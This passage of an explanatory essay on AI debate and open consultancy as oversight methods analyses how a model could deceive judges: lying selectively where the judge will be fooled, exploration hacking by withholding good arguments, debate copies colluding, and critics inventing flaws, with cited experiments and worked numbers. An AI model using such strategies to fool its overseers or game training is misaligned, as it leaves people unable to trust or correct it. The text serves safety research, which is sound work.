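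The early success supports Roger's view less than it seems to, because how convincing an answer can be depends on the best case a model can make for it, and an untrained model hasn't yet found its best case for a wrong answer. The relevant test is whether the right answer is still more convincing after the model has practised, and on these problems its advantage shrank.

Open-ended questions are probably a harsher test than the two-option questions Roger had in mind. A two-option question has only one false answer, but on a mathematics problem the correct answer has to be more convincing than whichever of countless wrong answers the model can present best. A trained consultant might therefore stay honest for longer on QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions for which Roger made his most confident forecast. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues is some evidence for this, although its judge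 could read the story.

### Could a better judge rescue the idea?

Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will expose flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. Debate adds a critic that adapts, but developers could instead update the judge. Roger's proposal already includes training the judge on randomly assigned consultancies with known answers, and repeating that training whenever the model improved would teach the judge to discount each new trick.

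Tricks spread easily from one question to another, which would help here. A habit that wins approval on a research plan, where nobody knows the right answer, would probably also appear on mathematics problems, where the judge can learn to distrust it. One side experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. When they used true answers to train the critic to classify a frozen proposer's solutions as right or wrong, it did reasonably well on new problems. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. Retraining the judge might fix either problem.

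However, that critic was as capable as the proposer, and a weaker judge may not be able to learn the same distinctions. Updating the judge on questions with known answers also does not address errors that occur only on questions without them, such as a kind of false assumption in experimental designs that has no counterpart in mathematics. Updating it without known answers would bring back the risk that the judge learns to believe the consultant.

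Another option is to replace the judge with a panel, since varied judges may be harder to exploit. Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining judges in experiments with prompted debaters. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method significantly improved the accuracy of groups of AI judges. Since no debater was trained against these panels, the results don't show how long a panel would stay accurate under such training.

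Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working longer than updating a reward model would, because the critic's ability grows with the proposer's. Their experiments don't compare the two methods, and developers could combine them. An updated judge might need less protection from long critiques, so a critic could explain a subtle error in full.

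## What is lost in testing against a model that wants to deceive

A model that defends a wrong answer is lying if it believes a different answer, but mistaken if it believes the one it defends. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that experiments with an answer key tend to count any defence of the wrong answer as a lie, whatever the model believes.

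Suppose a model knows the answers to 90 of 100 two-option questions and is mistaken about the other 10. If an experimenter makes it defend both answers to every question, it produces 100 arguments for wrong answers, of which 90 are lies and 10 are mistakes. If the model is well behaved and chooses which answer to defend, it argues for a wrong answer only on the 10 questions it is mistaken about. The experimenter can then measure how often the judge catches this model's mistakes, but not how the judge would respond if the model lied.

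A judge can sometimes catch a mistake more easily than a lie. In the story of the pilot who turns her ship around, a consultant that has misread the text might still quote an important line about the stowaway, which a lying consultant could deliberately leave out. A model can also lie about any subject, whereas its mistakes cluster on questions it finds hard. But judges in the 2024 experiments caught fewer of the model's own mistakes than of the wrong answers that experimenters assigned, so mistakes can also be harder to catch.

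### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a judge accepts every case for a right answer, and would also accept a case for the wrong answer on 20 of 100 questions. In assigned consultancy, the consultant defends about 50 wrong answers and the judge accepts about 10 of them, so the judge is 90% accurate.

Suppose the consultant chooses which answer to defend, knows all the correct answers and can predict the judge. It tells the truth on 80 questions and lies on the 20 where the judge will believe it. The judge accepts every answer, so it is right 80% of the time but catches none of the lies. Khan had this kind of model in mind when he objected that a schemer would use every chance to deceive that free choice gave it.

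A third consultant is honest but gets 10 hard questions wrong. The judge accepts eight of these wrong answers and rejects two, so the judge is 92% accurate. The table also includes a consultant that lies on every question.

| Consultant | Wrong answers defended | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip picks the answer (average) | 50 | 10 | 90% | 60 |
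| Honest, with 10 mistakes | 10 | 8 | 92% | 98 |
| Lies only where the judge will believe it | 20 | 20 | 80% | 100 |
| Lies on every question | 100 | 20 | 80% | 20 |

The honest consultant produces the highest accuracy but the least information about deception. A false case would persuade the judge on 20 questions, but this consultant defends the wrong answer on only eight of them, by mistake, so the other 12 go undetected. An experimenter who has the consultant defend both answers to every question, as Khan and colleagues did with their language-model judges, finds all 20.

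The judge's 90% accuracy in assigned consultancy is also higher than it would be in the worst case, because the coin flip assigns the right answer on half of the 20 vulnerable questions. But it can be used to bound the worst case. On each question, assigned consultancy gives the average of the judge's error rates for the two answers, while a saboteur picks whichever answer gives the higher rate. That higher rate is at least the average and at most twice the average. So if the judge errs in a share e of assigned consultancies, a saboteur that used the same arguments but chose its side would make the judge err on a share of questions between e and 2e. In the example, e is 10% and the saboteur reaches the upper limit of 20%.

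Human judges were 78% accurate and language-model judges 54% accurate with the most persuasive consultants that Khan and colleagues tested. Against a saboteur with the same arguments, human judges would therefore be between 56% and 78% accurate, and language-model judges between 8% and 54%. Someone with the verdicts for both sides of each question could calculate the exact figures.

A saboteur gains nothing by choosing its side in a two-option debate with a compulsory opponent, because the judge hears the case for both answers either way. Human judges' 88% accuracy in debate therefore doesn't need the same correction. Debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points with assigned answers, and against a saboteur it could be anywhere from 10 to 32 points. This calculation assumes the arguments stay the same, but a real saboteur might write better lies, or its two copies might collude so that the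 one defending the truth argues badly.

The last column of the table shows why training may not help. The judge accepts all 100 answers from the selective liar, and it would also accept all 100 from a consultant that knew every answer and always told the truth. Training on the judge's verdicts would reward both consultants equally, so it would give the liar no incentive to change. In Roger's terms, c and w are equal on the 20 vulnerable questions, and the model's own preference determines what it says.

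### How well assigned models lie

The accuracy of the worst-case range depends on how closely the lies in the experiment match those of a model that wants to deceive. An assigned consultant lies because it is prompted to, and the models in these studies had been rewarded for honesty in training.

Khan and colleagues describe the resulting problems in their appendices. Consultants and debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, even when the prompt told them not to. Slightly rewording part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of the questions. When the researchers gave the dishonest debater its own prompt with advice on deceiving the judge, judge accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to improve an argument.

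Concessions like these make oversight look better than it is. If the model concedes every time it is assigned a wrong answer, the judge scores 100% and the experimenter learns nothing about how the judge handles lies. In the 100-question example, suppose the assigned consultant concedes on 10 of the 20 questions where a good lie would have misled the judge. The judge's accuracy rises to 95%, and the experimenter concludes that a saboteur could mislead the judge on at most 10% of questions, when the true figure is 20%.

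The team partly avoided the problem by using long stories and the most plausible wrong answer to each question, so the consultant could usually find a quotation that seemed to support its side. It had less success with general knowledge tests and mathematics, where models had difficulty building a convincing false proof and sometimes pointed out the errors they had planted. Changing the prompt didn't fix this. Khan and colleagues suggest using models trained only to be helpful, without training in honesty. They also advise choosing prompts by how persuasive they make a debater on both sides of a question, instead of by how accurate they make the judge, since a prompt that makes debaters concede will raise the judge's accuracy.

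A model's average argument for a wrong answer can also be much less persuasive than its best one. When a debater wrote 16 versions of an argument, the scores that the selecting model gave them varied much more for wrong answers than for right ones. The researchers infer that many of the arguments for wrong answers were poor and that selection discarded them. This fits their finding that selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. A model that wanted to deceive would have a reason to select its most persuasive arguments itself.

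The opinion experiment by Carro and colleagues is harder to interpret. Debaters, like consultants, persuaded the judge more often when they argued for their own opinion, as one would expect if models argue badly for claims they don't believe. But the researchers also gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's opinion and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the argument against the model's opinion. It rated these arguments as clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more.

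Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. Psychologists have found this in people, but Carro and colleagues say it is unclear whether it applies to AI. Alternatively, the judge may have shared the models' opinions, in which case a model arguing against those opinions could write the better argument and still lose.

If that is right, the lower ratings are weak evidence about skill at lying. The questions were also mostly moral dilemmas, where someone can argue the other side without inventing facts. The concessions are better evidence that models assigned to lie do it poorly, and so is the earlier comparison in which human consultants with the wrong answer fooled judges far more often than GPT-4 did. Both concern models that are now several generations old, so experimenters need to check how well a current model lies before relying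 on its results.

### Training a model that has instructions to answer wrongly

Kenton and colleagues (2026) prompted their mathematics proposer to deceive the judge with a convincing solution whose final answer had to be wrong, and then trained it as usual. The prompt suggested first solving the problem correctly in private, then planting one subtle error, such as a wrong sign, and checking that the error changed the answer.

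At first the proposer obeyed the instruction, but clumsily. It made unexplained leaps, gave answers that its own working didn't support and sometimes gave itself away, in one case by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Its accuracy started much lower than that of proposers with the normal prompt. During training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was about the same as theirs. Late in training, its behaviour was indistinguishable from theirs. This happened with and without a critic, and the critic again helped to keep accuracy up after the peak.

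The researchers think ignoring the instruction was the easier way to win. Roger relied on this process in *Open consultancy*. But a lone proposer facing the weakened judge first learned to answer correctly, then to exploit the judge, though more slowly than a proposer with the normal prompt. Unlearning the instruction took about a fifth of the training.

In one set of runs with the weakened judge, the critic was also instructed to defend wrong solutions and invent flaws in right ones. Even after training, it kept making up arithmetic errors and bluffing, and the judge often believed it. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate, but the judge's verdicts were less accurate.

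The rewards probably explain why the proposer changed and the critic didn't. The critic was rewarded more when the judge rejected a solution, which encouraged it to invent flaws in right solutions. As the proposer improved, more of its solutions were right, so the critic's instructions more often matched what it was rewarded for. Critics with the opposite instruction, to confirm right solutions, had also learned to attack nearly everything. Reward overrode instructions in both directions, so these runs show that training can strongly reshape behaviour, but not that it favours honesty in general.

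Kenton and colleagues (2026) call prompted misalignment "a relatively mild stress test" and leave tests of learned misbehaviour to future work. They refer to research on sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to deceive and that kept deceiving after safety training. A model prompted to misbehave only has to learn to disregard an instruction in the text it reads, but a habit or aim from earlier training may be much harder to remove.

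The instruction was also easy to train away because it demanded a wrong answer every time. In the 100-question example, the judge accepts only 20 answers from the consultant that always lies, so that consultant could gain 80 acceptances by telling the truth. The consultant that lies only where the judge will believe the lie would gain none. A harder version of the experiment would tell the proposer to answer wrongly only when it expected the judge to accept the wrong answer.

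### Rare lies and arguments the model never tries

Even if lying lowers a model's reward, training takes time to stop the lying. *Open consultancy* lists this among the weaknesses that the method shares with debate. If a model can cause a catastrophe with a few actions, it may do so before training has removed the behaviour. In debate, the two copies of the model could cooperate, so that whichever copy has to defend the inconvenient answer argues badly and lets the other win. Training would eventually stop this, but perhaps too late to prevent a catastrophe.

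We learn almost nothing about such a model from its average accuracy. Suppose it answers 10,000 questions and lies only once, about whether a piece of code is safe to install. If it gets the rest right, its accuracy is 99.99%, and a random check of 100 answers has a 1% chance of including the lie. A coin-flip experiment can show whether the judge would have caught a lie about the code, provided that the test includes that question or one very like it.

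The second shared weakness is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours so that training can't reinforce them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviours the model sometimes tries. Suppose a good argument for an inconvenient truth would score 0.8 with the judge, but the model writes it only once in 10 million attempts. In a training run of 300,000 attempts, that argument has about a 3% chance of appearing at all. If the model's usual arguments for that truth score 0.5 and its lie scores 0.6, training will push it towards the lie.

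Roger's argument assumes that c measures the best case the model can make for the right answer. A model that holds back can lower c below w on any question it chooses, so that training rewards its lie. Having an opponent doesn't prevent this because, as Roger points out, debaters on opposite sides might not try to beat each other, and training only reinforces successful arguments they have already tried.

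The same problem is central to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account of what a developer would have to establish. The paper outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting is an AI company where an AI agent does research and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

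The argument has four main claims. Debate training has brought the model close to its best possible play. A model playing that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. This share stays small during use because the company keeps training the model on debates about its work. And a model with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards by leaving good strategies untried. They say nobody currently knows how to get one and call this a major gap in the argument. One idea is to train one debater further while its opponent stays fixed. If the opponent's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Another is to sample many arguments from a trusted model and take the best, to see how much improvement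 the untrusted model should have found. They expect a solution will also need new methods for looking inside the model.

The second claim needs judges without large systematic errors, since training can average out random errors but will exploit consistent ones. It also needs a form of debate that can handle obfuscated arguments. These contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation, so a dishonest debater can use them to avoid losing. Buhl and colleagues expect a newer protocol to solve this, but it assumes that small changes in the probabilities people assign to individual steps don't change the final result.

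The last two claims depend on the stakes being low, so that a few bad decisions can do little damage before the next round of training. If a single error could be disastrous, further training would come too late, and the developer would need a guarantee that the model won't behave differently once it is in use.

This approach doesn't require anyone to tell mistakes from lies. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and they treat every remaining error as if a capable enemy had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between rounds of training and at most 1% are wrong. The developer then has to assume 10 coordinated, deliberately harmful actions. The argument holds if causing a disaster would take 50 such actions, but fails if it would take only five.

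The error rate from a test of a well-behaved open consultant shouldn't be used in this calculation, however, because the 1% has to be a limit that holds for a model that might be looking for errors to exploit. This is why the exploration guarantee and the evidence about judges come first. Prompted experiments can contribute to the evidence about judges, but they can't show that training has converged or that a model has tried its best arguments. Buhl and colleagues themselves don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

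### Tests that keep the choice and add a motive

Besides assigning the answer at random or letting a well-behaved model choose it, experimenters can let the model choose and give it a reason to pick a wrong answer.

Experimenters first need to know what the model believes. Carro and colleagues asked each of their models every question five times, took the most common answer and then reworded the question to see whether the answer changed. They consider this a relatively weak way to measure beliefs, but it is a reasonable filter for factual questions. If an experimenter keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly and consistently before it has any motive to deceive, most of the wrong answers it defends later will be lies. But the filter also removes the hard questions, where the judge probably needs the most help.

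The simplest motive for defending a wrong answer is to persuade the judge. A consultant that cared only about this, and could predict the judge perfectly, would defend whichever answer had the highest-rated argument. In Roger's test with eight arguments for each answer, the share of questions on which a wrong answer gets the highest rating estimates how often this consultant would defend a wrong answer. Some wrong answers will get the highest rating by luck, because taking the highest of 16 noisy ratings favours arguments that the judge happened to overrate. Averaging several ratings of each argument before choosing would reduce this effect.

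A small change turns this into a test of sabotage. The experimenter submits the best argument for the wrong answer whenever the judge gives that answer more than a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise submits the best argument for the right answer. This imitates the selective liar in the 100-question example and measures the damage directly. The test needs no training. Because the model never has to decide to deceive anyone, the test avoids the problem of a consultant that picks its targets badly. The model still has to argue well for both sides, so the test needs the same checks for concessions as assigned consultancy.

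Roger's preferred experiment trains the consultant with a tiny added reward, b, for defending wrong answers. If the reward before this bonus is c for defending the right answer and w for defending the wrong one, training favours the right answer only when c − w is greater than b. With c at 0.7 and w at 0.6, a bonus of 0.05 shouldn't change the model's choice, but a bonus of 0.15 should.

Even a bonus of 0.01 would matter where the judge finds both answers equally convincing. Without the bonus, a consultant that knew all 100 answers in the example might tell the truth every time, even though nothing in its reward favoured the truth on the 20 vulnerable questions. With the bonus, it would learn to lie on only those 20. Repeating the run with larger bonuses would show how many questions favour the truth by a small margin and how many by a large one.

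The bonus requires an answer key, which an experiment has. To reward lies rather than mistakes, the experimenter could instead give the bonus when the consultant defends a different answer from the one it gave before training. Either way, the model tries to earn as much reward as it can, so it has no reason to hold back its best arguments. The test therefore measures what the judge's verdicts reward and doesn't detect exploration hacking.

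An easier option is to prompt a model to mislead the judge as often as possible and let it choose which questions to lie on. The experimenter would first have the model defend both the correct and the incorrect answer to every question to find out where lies succeed, then count how many of those questions the model picks. In the 100-question example, a model that lied on 20 questions at random would fool the judge on about four of them, leaving the judge 96% accurate. A model that picked perfectly would leave the judge 80% accurate. The result would show how close current models are to the worst case, and repeating the test on each new model would show whether they were getting closer.

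Carro and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up their own opinion to suit the judge more often in consultancy than in debate, while the two OpenAI models they tested did so more often in debate. The effect of an opponent on a model's willingness to argue against its beliefs may therefore vary by model. Tests with factual questions would show whether the effect on lying also varies.

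In the most demanding test, researchers would first train a model to deceive, perhaps only on one subject or only when it expected to succeed. They would then train it further with open consultancy or debate and see whether the deception disappeared, persisted or became harder to notice. They could also train a model to withhold its best arguments and check whether any of the proposed exploration tests detected it. Buhl and colleagues suggest experiments like these for ruling out exploration hacking. Because the researchers would have created the motive, they would know what the model was hiding, which they can't know about a model that became deceptive by itself. But a motive created this way may be easier or harder to remove than one that arose during ordinary training, so success in these tests wouldn't guarantee success against a model that became deceptive by itself.
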